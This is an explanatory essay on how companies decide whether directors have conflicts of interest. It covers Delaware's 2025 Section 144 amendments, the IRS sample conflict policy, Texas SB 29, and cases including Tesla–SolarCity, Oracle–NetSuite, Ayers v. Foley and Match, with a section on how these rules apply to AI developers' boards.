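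The third founder has 34%, which is above the statute's fixed minimum of one-third, and may be a controlling stockholder. Crossing one-third is not enough by itself, because the holder must also have managerial authority, which a passive investment fund with 34% would lack. When the board chooses a procedure for the deal, it has to decide whether this founder's power is functionally equivalent to a majority owner's. A court may decide that question again if stockholders sue.

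A founder with close to one-third of the shares may be able to choose whether she is above or below the line. If the company bought back 4% of its shares, all from other people, a founder with 32% would reach exactly one-third. One with 34% could drop below it by selling less than 1% of the company. Some attempts to stay below the line would fail, because the statute adds the holdings of affiliates and associates, and people who act together under an agreement can form a control group. The statute also counts votes instead of economic ownership. A founder with 15% of the shares would have about 64% of the votes if each of her shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one.

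A founder below the one-third threshold can still have a conflict. If she sells a building to the company, she is a party to the sale, so she is not a disinterested director. The board must also consider whether the other directors have material relationships with her. But under the one-third rule she cannot be treated as the company's controller, so stockholders who worry that nobody on the board will refuse her do not get the extra safeguards that would come with that status.

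### Benefits that all stockholders share

Suppose an AI developer can release a model now or spend three more months testing its safety, and an immediate release would raise the value of every share by 10%. A director with $50 million of stock would gain $5 million. Most people would expect that sum to influence her, but it is not a material interest under Section 144(e) because the gain goes to stockholders generally, in proportion to their shares. An honest determining body would therefore have to conclude that she had no conflict.

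The other definitions leave out the decision for related reasons. Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder transaction covers deals with the controller and deals that give the controller a benefit not shared with stockholders generally. Item 404 requires a transaction in which a related person has an interest. Exchange independence tests do not disqualify a director for owning the company's stock. A product release isn't a transaction under Subchapter F, so the subchapter's closed list neither treats it as a conflict nor protects it from challenge. The comment to Subchapter F leaves such decisions to the courts.

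At an ordinary company this omission is deliberate and sensible, because stockholders usually want directors to gain when stockholders do. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 Delaware opinion, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster explained that directors traditionally owe duties to stockholders as investors in that particular corporation. On that view, harm to the public or to the stockholders' other investments does not create a competing loyalty. Even at a public benefit corporation, owning the company's stock does not generally give directors a conflict of interest.

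A decision that affects everyone can still give some people a private benefit. An executive who earns a bonus only if the model launches by December has a benefit that other stockholders do not. A director who owns shares in the data centre company that will run the model may have one too. The determining body could find a conflict in either case, but recusing those two people would still leave the decision to colleagues whose stock would rise with an early release.

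Plaintiffs have alleged private benefits even in decisions that formally treat all stockholders alike. When a Delaware company planned to reincorporate in Nevada, its stockholders alleged that the move would give the controller and other insiders greater protection from lawsuits, a benefit the other stockholders would not share equally. The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed in February 2024, according to the MBCA Newsletter's *Schedule F. MBCA Amendments* (2025), but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a year later. A stockholder who objected only that the directors preferred revenue to safety would have no such private benefit to identify.

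To cover a mission conflict, a definition must be based on what the decision is about, as OpenAI's term "safety and security issues" is, rather than on who gains from it. Such a definition would include the early release even if every director owned the same number of shares. Someone would also have to decide which launches, contracts and budgets raise a safety issue, which can't be determined from a register of shareholdings.

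## Who makes the determination and who can overturn it

Someone still has to apply the definition to the facts. A company can leave that to the person with the interest, to its general counsel (the head of its legal department), to the remaining directors or to a standing committee. A court may reconsider the answer if a stockholder sues.

| Determining body | Incentive | Information | Typical failure |
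|---|---|---|---|
| Interested person | Wants to take part, and often wants the deal | Knows the interest best, but may misjudge its effect | Decides that the interest is too small to matter |
| General counsel | Often owes the job to the chief executive | Sees the questionnaires, the contracts and the rules | Gives a narrow legal answer, or is strict only with junior people |
| Remaining directors | Want to stay on good terms with a colleague | Know the business, and the interest if someone discloses it | Accept a colleague's assurance |
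| Standing committee | Shares the directors' loyalties, but has a reputation for care to protect | Can compare a case with earlier ones | Never sees the matters that nobody refers to it |
| Court | Has no stake in the company | Relies on what the parties bring | Rules years later, or never hears of the matter |

These are tendencies, and a brave general counsel may do better than a timid committee. Letting the interested person decide is quick and keeps their finances private, but it can fail even under a clear rule, as it did when federal judges heard cases involving companies whose shares they owned.

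A general counsel is well placed to notice a conflict because questionnaires and contracts pass through the legal department. But if announcing one would exclude the chief executive who hired her, she will find that much harder and may prefer to advise and let others decide. At Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, two directors reviewing a stock award to the chairman in 2024 asked the general counsel for a memorandum on Delaware law and then decided for themselves, as Vice Chancellor Will recounts in *Ayers v. Foley* (2026).

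Those two directors were the company's standing committee for transactions with insiders. They reviewed the award only because the committee that sets pay, which could have approved it alone, chose to refer it to them.

A company can also combine these bodies. For example, the general counsel can screen every contract and a committee can decide the doubtful ones. The D.C. Bar's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2018) recommends that charities explain at what level they determine whether a conflict exists and at what level they review the conflicts they find.

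### The procedure in the IRS sample policy

One of the clearest written procedures is in the instructions to Form 1023, which American charities file to apply for tax exemption. The IRS, the federal tax agency, includes a sample conflict of interest policy there. It works as follows:

1. A director, principal officer or committee member with a financial interest discloses it, along with the material facts, and may discuss it with the board or committee.
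2. That person leaves the meeting. The remaining members discuss whether a conflict of interest exists and vote on it.
3. If they find a conflict, the interested person may make a presentation about the proposed deal but must leave again before the others discuss it and vote.
4. The chair appoints a disinterested person or committee, if appropriate, to investigate alternatives.
5. If the charity cannot reasonably get a better deal from someone without a conflict, the disinterested directors decide by majority vote whether this one is fair and in the charity's interest.

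Under the policy, a financial interest is a conflict only if the board or committee decides it is. Suppose a charity with seven directors wants to buy $900 of laptops from a shop that one of them owns. She discloses this and leaves, and the other six agree that the sum is too small to influence anyone. She can then return and vote on the purchase. This avoids a needless recusal, but she could also vote on buying $900,000 of equipment from her shop if the other six made the same finding.

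The policy does make a wrong finding easier to trace. The minutes must name the person with the interest, describe that interest, and record what the board did to determine whether there was a conflict and what it decided, even if it found none. They do not have to give the board's reasons, which a later critic would probably want most.

The voting rules also have a gap. Only disinterested directors vote on the deal itself, but all the "remaining" members vote on whether a conflict exists. If three of the seven directors owned shares in the same supplier and the board took their cases one at a time, two of them could vote on whether the third had a conflict. A charity could prevent this by sending all three out together.

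The IRS's *Form 1023* guidance recommends that charities adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, partly as protection against charges of impropriety, but they don't have to. Its sample policy covers only financial interests and provides no appeal once the remaining board or committee members decide whether a conflict exists. The IRS oversees charities, though, and could question a deal that enriched an insider.

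### Delaware's 2025 law, step by step

Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on March 25, 2025, rewriting Section 144 and giving boards a larger part in deciding who is disinterested. Many people saw the bill as an attempt to keep companies that were considering leaving the state after recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

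Suppose a company with nine directors wants to buy a building from one of them, and another director is the seller's business partner. Section 144, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the board protect the purchase in two steps. All the directors, or all the members of a committee, must know the material facts about the deal and the seller's interest in it. A majority of the disinterested directors must then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence (extreme carelessness). If the other seven directors are disinterested, four votes are enough. The seller may stay in the room, which the IRS sample policy does not allow, and he counts towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote.

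The procedure changes if most of the board has a conflict. If five of the nine directors had a stake in the building, the deal would have to go to a committee of at least two directors, each of whom the board "has determined" to be disinterested. The original bill did not include this requirement. Law professor Ann Lipton, quoted in *DGCL Amendments* (2025), explained that it would have let a board with four conflicted members and one disinterested member clear such a deal on the one member's vote. The committee is an improvement, but a mostly conflicted board still chooses the committee's members and decides that they have no conflict.

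If a company relies on directors' approval for a deal with its controlling stockholder, it always needs such a committee, with express authority to negotiate the deal and to reject it. The company can rely on a stockholder vote instead, but a deal that takes the company private needs both the committee's approval and the vote.

The committee's protection can survive a mistake about its members. Debevoise's *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Changes to Treatment of Conflicted Transactions* (2025) explains that the board only has to determine in good faith that the members are disinterested. Suppose a committee of three approves a deal unanimously, and one member later turns out to have had an interest in it. The protection stands because the other two still make up a majority of the disinterested members. If all three had an interest, the deal would have no disinterested vote to rely on.

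At a listed company, the statute further protects the board's judgement with a "heightened presumption". If the board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. If a controlling stockholder is involved, she must also meet the same criteria for independence from that stockholder. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that she has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. The fact that an interested person put her on the board is not, by itself, evidence against her.

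### From the court's judgement to the board's

The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Delaware’s New Corporate Transaction Rules* explains that before SB 21, a Delaware judge did not automatically treat a director who met the stock exchange's criteria as independent. The judge looked at the director's ties to the person who stood to benefit from the particular deal. *Delaware Legislature Guts Legal Protections for Public Stockholders of Controlled Corporations*, by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents stockholders, quotes an earlier Delaware opinion that called this a "flexible, fact-based approach".

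At a listed company, the judge now starts from the board's finding and asks whether the complaint contains facts strong enough to rebut it. The board may have made that finding before anyone proposed the deal, since it concerns the director's general status. The plaintiff must also supply the facts at the start of the lawsuit, usually before questioning any director under oath.

James Craigie left a friend out of his questionnaires at Church & Dwight. If a deal had benefited that friend, a stockholder who knew about their trips might have had enough to rebut the presumption. Without that knowledge, the stockholder would have had nothing to plead, and the board's finding would have stood even though it relied on Craigie's own incomplete answers.

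Under the statute, judges can still ask whether the directors knew the material facts, acted in good faith or were grossly negligent. Pacces (2026), in *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21*, argues that the central problem is opportunistic use of power by controlling stockholders, and that the courts can still police companies that follow the new procedures opportunistically. Whether they can do so depends on how readily judges let plaintiffs overcome the presumption.

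### Rutledge v. Clearway

The first major challenge to SB 21 was about whether the legislature had the power to pass it. In April 2024 Clearway Energy bought an asset from its majority stockholder, Clearway Energy Group. A committee approved the purchase, and the board had determined that the committee's members were independent under New York Stock Exchange standards. Stockholders did not vote on it. These facts were undisputed, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025).

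A stockholder named Rutledge sued in May 2025, alleging that the company had overpaid for the asset, which related to a wind project in Idaho. Under earlier case law, a deal with a controlling stockholder that had only a committee's approval would have faced entire fairness review. SB 21 applied retroactively to this deal, so a committee's approval could now be enough to protect it. Rutledge argued that the state constitution did not allow the legislature to limit the Court of Chancery's powers in this way or to take away an existing claim.

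The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. According to Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, the justices thought the law changed how the Court of Chancery reviews such claims and what remedies it can give, but left the claims in that court. The justices also thought it "highly questionable" that Rutledge had lost any property right, because he could still pursue his case and had no vested right to the old rules. The decision was unanimous, according to Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*.

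The justices upheld SB 21, but they did not decide whether Clearway's committee was disinterested or whether the price was fair. Their ruling is therefore not evidence that boards apply the law well.

### Ayers v. Foley

On June 15, 2026, Vice Chancellor Will became the first judge to interpret the presumption. William Foley, the founder and non-executive chairman of Fidelity National Financial, owned less than 4% of its stock. In October 2024 a news article quoted him as wanting to move away from his public companies. He asked for $60 million in restricted shares to stay. Two members of the compensation committee looked at market research and thought $44 million was in line with other companies. One of them, Cary Thompson, then negotiated an award of $50 million over three years.

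Thompson had settled the outline of the award before the committee voted. He abstained from the vote because he had negotiated with Foley and because he worked at Bank of America, which did business with the company. The two members of the related-person committee met with a pay consultant, reviewed a report on the consultant's independence, read the general counsel's memorandum and approved the award by email. Patrick Ayers, a stockholder, called their review an empty formality and sued.

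Ayers's claim about the award belonged to the company, so he had to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile. That meant showing that at least six of its 11 directors could not have considered the request impartially. Foley counted as one of the six. Ayers conceded that five other directors were independent of Foley, so he had to succeed against all of the remaining five. He failed on three of them, whom the board had classified as independent under exchange rules, and Will did not need to consider the other two.

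Ayers relied on several ties between those three directors and Foley:

- All three sat on boards of other companies linked to Foley, and Ayers added up the fees that two of them had received over ten years. He did not explain why those sums mattered to directors who were successful professionals.
- All three had invested alongside Foley in the owner of the Vegas Golden Knights hockey team, and two had also invested with him in European soccer clubs. These were small minority stakes, and Ayers did not allege that they gave Foley any power over the directors.
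- One worked at a private equity firm that had done deals with Foley's companies, and another was a limited partner in a business where Foley chaired the general partner. Ayers did not specify any material benefit that either man had received from Foley as a result.

Will concluded that "substantial" refers more to the importance of the facts than to their number. Ties are considered together, but trivial ones do not become enough "simply by force of accumulation". The board had itself considered the sports investments and found that none disqualified the directors.

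The presumption may not have changed the result. Will cited older decisions that had already refused to infer bias from shared board seats, and wrote that the argument about sports teams failed even the pre-SB 21 pleading standard. A harder test would be a director with one serious tie, such as a large private loan from the chairman, where the plaintiff could describe only some of the loan's terms. A trial-level opinion on weak allegations is weak evidence of how often the presumption will block a strong claim, and the Delaware Supreme Court could still interpret the presumption differently.

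The presumption did not protect the directors' own pay, because it covers only transactions to which a director is not a party, and directors who set their own pay are parties to it. Without a stockholder vote, they had to meet the entire fairness standard. Ayers alleged that their average pay was above the median at comparable companies by 21% in 2022, 38% in 2023 and 67% in 2024, when each non-employee director received a special stock award of $100,000. The company answered that its profit margin led the industry. Will called its points persuasive but said she could not settle a factual dispute at that stage. The claim for breach of duty went ahead against the committee members who had set the pay, and all the directors who received it still faced a claim that could require them to return some of it.

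Ayers first described the two decisions as a trade in which the directors gave Foley his award and he did not object to theirs, but Ayers's lawyer later dropped that theory. Will treated them as separate transactions, partly because the second committee approved Foley's award two weeks after the directors' pay was final. A company that wants the presumption to apply therefore has good reason to decide an insider's award separately from its directors' own.

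### Predictability and its critics

Supporters of SB 21 argue that companies need to know in advance which procedure will protect a deal. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, promised "clarity and predictability", according to Klehr Harrison. If a judge may reconsider every friendship years later, a careful board cannot be sure that any committee will be good enough. The uncertainty also gives weak lawsuits some value, because a company may pay to settle a case it would probably win. Before the bill passed, Governance Intelligence's *What Boards Should Know About Delaware’s Planned Reforms* predicted that it would substantially reduce stockholder suits and help boards get more of the remaining ones dismissed early.

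The *Ayers* ruling pleased this side. Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, wrote that it should give directors "welcome comfort". Bouchard, Darby and Lu, in *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, agree that it makes it materially harder for plaintiffs to challenge a director's independence.

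Critics object to relying so heavily on stock exchange standards. Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025) reports that the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to the governor that findings of independence generally rest on voluntary answers to questionnaires and can miss undisclosed conflicts. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Letter on Delaware Senate Bill 21* also argues that other states can copy a statute more easily than they can copy an experienced court, so Delaware may weaken its own appeal by relying less on its judges.

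Lipton called the changes a "wholesale repudiation" of Delaware's tradition of making law through court decisions, according to the National Law Review. She thought they came closest to the rule-bound approach of the Model Business Corporation Act. The comparison fits the procedures, but Delaware kept an open standard for what counts as a material interest or relationship.

Her response to *Ayers* is more mixed. In a passage quoted by Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness*, she notes that Section 144 does not mention the court rule on when a stockholder may sue on the company's behalf, and that the older cases under that rule use different terms. But she also sees the difficulty of defining independence one way for approving a deal and another way for deciding whether to sue over it. If the rest of Section 144's procedures also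 apply to decisions about lawsuits, she says, the ruling could significantly affect special litigation committees, the groups of directors who decide whether a company should pursue a claim against its own insiders.

Both sides include lawyers with money at stake. Kessler Topaz earns fees from suits that SB 21 makes harder to bring. Mirvis (2025) works at Wachtell, a firm known for defending boards. He wrote in *SB 21's § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, several months after the law passed, that "no part of the sky has fallen". His observation carries limited weight because few outsiders would have learned by then if boards were wrongly clearing their colleagues. A fall in the number of lawsuits would be just as ambiguous, because the law could be discouraging good claims along with bad ones.

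### Directors appointed under the chief executive

Under SB 21, a director's appointment by an interested person is not by itself evidence of bias, and Skadden points out that the presumption covers such directors too. This part of the dispute can be measured. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, studied whether directors monitor a chief executive less closely if they joined the board after he took office. They called these directors "co-opted" because a chief executive usually has some influence over who joins during his tenure.

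As the share of co-opted directors (those appointed after the chief executive took office) rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. His pay also rose, but its link to performance did not strengthen to match. The share of directors who were independent and appointed before the chief executive predicted close monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors did. Coles, Daniel and Naveen concluded that co-opted independent directors behave as though they were not independent.

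The study examines general oversight and does not measure how directors vote on whether a colleague has a conflict. The share of co-opted directors also tends to rise with a chief executive's tenure, and some long-serving chief executives have earned their boards' trust. Even so, the findings give reason to doubt that independence under stock exchange rules is enough when the chief executive has the interest. A board that still has directors who joined before the chief executive took office could let them make the determination.

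### The Texas alternative

Texas lets a company ask a court, before a deal goes ahead, whether the directors reviewing it are independent. Under Senate Bill 29 (SB 29), enacted in May 2025, the board of a listed company can form a committee of independent and disinterested directors to review transactions with a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder. Other companies can opt in. The company may then petition the Texas Business Court, a new court for commercial disputes, to determine whether the committee's members are independent and disinterested.

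The company must notify its shareholders, and the court decides which lawyers will represent the company and the shareholders other than the insider. The judge then hears evidence and rules. A finding in the committee's favour is decisive in later litigation unless someone uses facts the court did not have to prove that a member was not independent or disinterested.

This gives a company much of the certainty that SB 21's supporters want and leaves the judgement about individual directors to someone outside the board. A member whose independence is in doubt can also step down before negotiations, which is much cheaper than unwinding a deal afterwards.

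An early hearing has its own weaknesses. The company controls most of the evidence, and shareholders may know too little to contest it before a deal has drawn attention. The board may also form the committee before anyone has proposed a particular transaction, so the judge could approve a director who seems unconnected to any likely counterparty but buys shares in one a year later. The exception for new facts covers that case, but a shareholder would have to discover the purchase.

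The court also considers only the question the company brings to it. If the board decides that an insider's contract is ordinary business, it has no reason to form a committee or file a petition. SB 29 therefore lets a court correct a poor choice of committee members, but the board still decides whether to treat the matter as a conflict at all.

### Which rules cover which AI developer

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation and filed a registration statement for a public share offering in 2026. The heightened presumption applies only if its stock is listed on a national exchange, in which case it covers any director whom the board finds independent under the exchange's rules. If other judges follow *Ayers*, the presumption may also help directors defeat a suit brought on the company's behalf over a decision that is not a deal with an insider, such as releasing a model early.

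OpenAI's for-profit arm is also a Delaware corporation, but its shares are not listed. It can use SB 21's procedures, including the committee whose members the board has determined to be disinterested. The heightened presumption would apply only if the company listed its shares. Until then, a judge would examine a director's ties to Sam Altman, for example, without giving the board's view that extra weight. The nonprofit that controls the company has no shares to list, and state attorneys general, who oversee charities, can question its decisions.

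Elon Musk's main companies have their legal homes in Texas. Tesla moved there from Delaware in 2024 and is listed on Nasdaq, so it can ask the Texas Business Court to approve a committee before a deal with Musk. SpaceX, which moved to Texas the same year and absorbed Musk's AI developer, xAI, in February 2026, can use the same procedure if it has listed voting shares or has opted in. SB 29 also lets listed companies require a shareholder to own up to 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted the 3% threshold in May 2025. A stake that size in Tesla costs tens of billions of dollars, so few shareholders could ask a court to overturn the board's view of who has a conflict.

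## Special committees and keeping the recused person out

If the chief executive or the largest stockholder has the conflict, sending him out of the room may achieve little, because the colleagues who stay may depend on him. The board can give the matter to a special committee instead, but the committee can be just as dependent if the board chooses its members badly or gives it too little power.

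### What a working committee needs

Much of the standard procedure comes from *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (*MFW*), a 2014 Delaware case in which a controlling stockholder bought out everyone else. Justice Valihura (2023), in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, lists the conditions for reviewing such a buyout under the lenient business judgment rule. The controller had to make the deal depend on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the other stockholders. The committee had to be independent, choose its own advisers, have the power "to say no definitively" and negotiate the price with care. The stockholders' vote had to be informed and uncoerced. A later case clarified that the controller must accept both approvals at the outset, so that he can't offer a stockholder vote as a concession in price negotiations.

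A committee also needs an information wall, or the insider may learn the lowest price it would accept. Every one of these protections depends on an earlier conflict determination:

| What the committee needs | Why | What someone must already have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Formation before bargaining starts | The first figure mentioned tends to anchor the later ones | That the proposal involves a conflict, while it is still only an idea |
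| Members free of ties | A member who depends on the insider may give way or pass on what the committee is thinking | Whether each candidate's ties to the insider count |
| Its own advisers | A bank that expects more work from the insider may favor his price | Whether the adviser's ties count |
| Power to say no | Without it, the committee can only improve the terms | That the conflict is serious enough to take the matter away from the board |
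| An information wall | The other side can use what the insider learns | Who is on the other side, including relatives and business partners |

A board that forms a committee of three, advised by a bank and a law firm, has made at least six decisions about conflicts of interest: one about the insider, three about the committee members and two about the advisers. These decisions can go out of date, because a director who has no interest in a deal at first may acquire one later.

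### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

In early 2016 SolarCity, a solar panel company founded by two of Elon Musk's cousins, was running short of cash. Musk was its chairman and owned about 21.9% of its stock. He was also chairman and chief executive of Tesla and owned about 22% of its stock. He asked Tesla's chief financial officer to prepare a presentation on a merger and took the idea to Tesla's board, which declined to pursue it in February and March but agreed at the end of May.

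If Tesla overpaid for SolarCity by $100 million, Musk would lose about $22 million as a Tesla stockholder and gain about $21.9 million as a SolarCity stockholder, so his shares gave him almost no reason to want a high price. But he had other reasons to want a deal at any reasonable price. His cousins had founded SolarCity, and his rocket company, SpaceX, had bought $255 million of its bonds. The stockholders who later sued called the purchase a bailout. A determining body that looked only for a gain from overpayment would have missed most of his interest in the deal.

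Tesla's board decided that Musk and another director, Antonio Gracias, should not vote. It told stockholders this was because both men sat on SolarCity's board. That reason did not apply to Kimbal Musk, Elon's brother, who owned SolarCity shares and had borrowed heavily against them. He took part in the discussions and the vote. Two other directors ran venture capital firms that were among SolarCity's larger investors. The plaintiffs argued that six of the seven directors, all but Robyn Denholm, had conflicts.

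Elon Musk's recusal was also only partial. The board let him attend some meetings and strategic discussions because he knew the solar industry. In *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Slights (2022) found that Musk also talked with SolarCity and with Evercore, Tesla's bank, without the board's knowledge. At one point Musk set up daily meetings with Evercore. When the bankers concluded that Tesla should lower its offer, they told him before they told the board.

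The board did not form a special committee, "for reasons unexplained", as Slights put it. Denholm led the negotiations instead, although the plaintiffs pointed out that no minutes or resolution had put her in charge. Tesla first offered between 0.122 and 0.131 of its own shares for each SolarCity share, worth $26.50 to $28.50. Evercore then discovered that SolarCity might soon have less cash than a loan required it to hold, and Tesla cut the offer to 0.110. The deal was worth $25.37 a share, or about $2.6 billion in total, when the companies announced it. Tesla's stock later fell, so the price at closing was $20.35 a share, or about $2.1 billion.

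The plaintiffs sought more than $13 billion. The other directors settled for $60 million, which insurance paid, and Musk went to trial alone. Slights assumed that the entire fairness test applied, without deciding whether Musk controlled Tesla, and asked whether the deal could pass it.

Slights called the process behind Tesla's purchase of SolarCity "far from perfect". Valihura counts 11 flaws and six strengths in the process Slights described, and most of the flaws involve Musk. On the positive side, the board had refused Musk's request for a loan to keep SolarCity going until the deal closed, and it had put off the purchase until Tesla had dealt with its own production problems. Denholm had spent hundreds of hours on the negotiations, and about 85% of the votes cast by Tesla's stockholders favored the purchase. Slights also found the price fair. He did not believe the plaintiffs' expert,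 who testified that SolarCity was worth nothing. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in June 2023, although it thought part of his reasoning about SolarCity's share price was mistaken.

*Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023) states its conclusion in its title. The Tesla case shows that a conflicted deal can survive the strictest test even if the board skips the committee and the insider keeps intervening, but it is weak evidence that partial recusal works. Musk won partly because a judge found one director "extraordinarily credible", and partly because his opponents relied on a valuation that did not hold up. The finding that the price was fair also does not establish that Tesla got the best available price, since a committee might have paid less or rejected the deal.

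Slights thought that Musk should have withdrawn entirely and given "targeted input only when asked to do so", under recorded rules. He also thought the board should have formed a committee, even a committee of one. That would have let Tesla use Musk's knowledge of solar power without giving him access to its bankers. Valihura agreed that a committee was the best practice but wrote that Delaware law does not require one. A board that does not form a committee risks an entire fairness trial, and this lawsuit lasted from late 2016 until the appeal in 2023.

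### Oracle's purchase of NetSuite

Larry Ellison founded Oracle, the business software company, and later co-founded NetSuite, which sold similar software to smaller customers. In 2016 he owned about 28.4% of Oracle and 39.8% of NetSuite. Unlike Musk, he would profit directly if Oracle overpaid for NetSuite. An overpayment of $100 million would cost him about $28.4 million through his Oracle shares but gain him about $39.8 million through his NetSuite shares.

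Ellison had for years told "anyone who would listen" that Oracle should buy NetSuite, Vice Chancellor Glasscock wrote in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (2023). But when management first proposed the purchase to the board, in January 2016 at Ellison's California estate, he recused himself and left the room before the presentation. The other directors told Oracle's chief executives, Safra Catz and Mark Hurd, to find out whether NetSuite was interested but not to discuss price.

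A few days later Catz had dinner with NetSuite's chief executive, who said he would expect a valuation like the one in another recent software takeover. Years later, Glasscock had to decide from conflicting evidence about their conversations whether Catz had begun negotiating, and he found that she had not. Forming the committee before the dinner could have avoided the dispute by letting the committee make the first approach itself.

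A special committee then negotiated the deal. Oracle paid $109 a share. The total was $9.4 billion, according to *Latham Secures Complete Appellate Win Larry Ellison and Safra Catz* (2025), an announcement by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that defended the two executives. Oracle's stockholders did not vote on the deal.

After a ten-day trial, Glasscock found that the committee had worked well and was independent of Ellison. He also found that Ellison did not control Oracle and had stayed out of the purchase. Glasscock acknowledged that Ellison could plausibly have swayed the directors if he had tried. But he did not think a respected founder who withdraws from a deal should face entire fairness review merely because he could have influenced it.

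The plaintiffs also argued that Ellison had misled the committee by not disclosing his plans for NetSuite after the purchase. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2025 (Reynolds, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Ruling That Oracle Founder's Undisclosed Post-Merger Plans Didn't*). According to the case summary in Midpage's *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative* (2025), the committee already knew about NetSuite's business direction and its competition with Oracle, so the plans were not material. An insider who withdraws from a deal still has to tell the committee the material facts he knows, and a strict information wall should leave him a way to do so.

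| | Tesla and SolarCity | Oracle and NetSuite |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's share of the buyer | About 22% | About 28.4% |
| Insider's share of the target | About 21.9% | About 39.8% |
| Price | $2.6 billion when announced, $2.1 billion at closing | $9.4 billion |
| Insider's part in the decision | Did not vote, but attended some meetings and spoke to the bankers | Left before the first presentation |
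| Who negotiated | One director, without a committee | A special committee |
| Test the trial court applied | Entire fairness | Business judgment rule |
| Trial court's finding | Flawed process, fair price | Independent and well-functioning committee |
| Appeal | Affirmed, June 2023 | Affirmed, January 2025 |

Musk and Ellison both won, but only Musk had to prove that the price was fair. The comparison is imperfect because Musk was still chief executive of Tesla, while Ellison had given up that job at Oracle in 2014. Although Ellison recused himself carefully, the lawsuit that Oracle's stockholders filed in May 2017 lasted nearly eight years.

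Glasscock did not decide whether a committee alone would have been enough if Ellison had controlled the company. *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms High Bar for Proving Control*, a law firm's note on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggested that the appeal ruling pointed towards accepting a committee alone where a minority stockholder might be a controller. Two months after the ruling, the legislature wrote a similar rule into Section 144.

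### Committees that gave way

In *Kahn v. Tremont* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1997), the investor Harold Simmons controlled both sides of a sale. Tremont, one of his companies, bought a block of shares in a second Simmons company from a third. A committee of three directors negotiated for Tremont, but all three had earlier ties to Simmons or his companies, some of them well paid. The committee's bank had also worked for companies connected with him, and two of the members left most of the work to the third. The trial judge had relied on the committee to make the plaintiff prove that the deal was unfair. The Supreme Court reversed because the committee did not justify putting that burden on the plaintiff, and it sent the case back for the defendants to prove that the deal was fair.

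A stricter conflict determination for each member and adviser could have prevented much of this. It would have helped less at Southern Peru, a copper producer whose majority owner, Grupo México, wanted it to buy another mining company from the group. Everyone knew Grupo México had a conflict, and the board formed a committee. Grupo México asked for Southern Peru stock worth about $3.1 billion. The committee's bankers could not value the mining company at anywhere near that much. Rather than refuse, the committee adopted ways of comparing the two companies that made the price look reasonable, and approved a deal close to what Grupo México had asked for.

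Leo Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, thought the committee had fallen into a "controlled mindset". Its members saw their job as finding a way to do the deal the owner wanted, and did not seriously consider turning it down, even though they had the formal power to do so. In 2011 he ordered damages of $1.347 billion, which came to more than $2 billion with interest. The Supreme Court affirmed the next year.

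### The Stanford professors

Special litigation committees face the same problem when they consider lawsuits against a company's insiders. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* explains that a board whose members are mostly conflicted can appoint such a committee to investigate the claim, and the committee may recommend that the court dismiss the case.

Oracle formed a special committee after stockholders accused Ellison and three other directors or officers of selling shares while they knew the company would miss its forecasts. The committee's two members were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the share sales. They produced a report of more than a thousand pages and recommended dismissing the case. But one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members. Another accused director was a major donor to the university, and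 Ellison had made large charitable gifts and considered giving more to Stanford.

In 2003 Strine refused to dismiss the case. Neither professor on the committee stood to gain money from clearing the defendants, and he did not accuse them of bad faith. But a litigation committee had to prove its independence, and he doubted that people could easily judge whether a colleague and donors to their university had committed insider trading. A conventional list of financial and family ties would have missed this problem. The defendants won in 2004, after the parties had gathered evidence, so the committee may have been right to clear them even though it was the wrong body to decide.

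Judges still look closely at committee members' ties to defendants. In January 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused a litigation committee's request to end a case against directors of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. One of the committee's two members had connections to a defendant that raised a material question about his independence, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate*.

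### One compromised member

In April 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court decided *In re Match Group*, which concerned the separation of the dating company Match from IAC, its controlling stockholder. A committee of three had negotiated for Match, and the other stockholders had approved the deal. One committee member had been a senior executive at IAC. The trial judge thought this did not matter because most of the committee was independent. The Supreme Court held that under *MFW* every member must be independent, and that both approvals, from the committee and the other stockholders, are required for any deal in which a controller receives a special benefit. Until then, lawyers had argued about whether *MFW* applied only to buyouts.

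One good argument for the strict rule is that a single compromised member can steer the discussion, discourage a colleague from refusing, or tell the controller how far the committee will go, even if the others outvote him. Another is that the rule gives the board a strong reason to check each candidate carefully. The main argument against it is that the company could lose the protection it gained from everyone else's careful work because of one friendship discovered years later.

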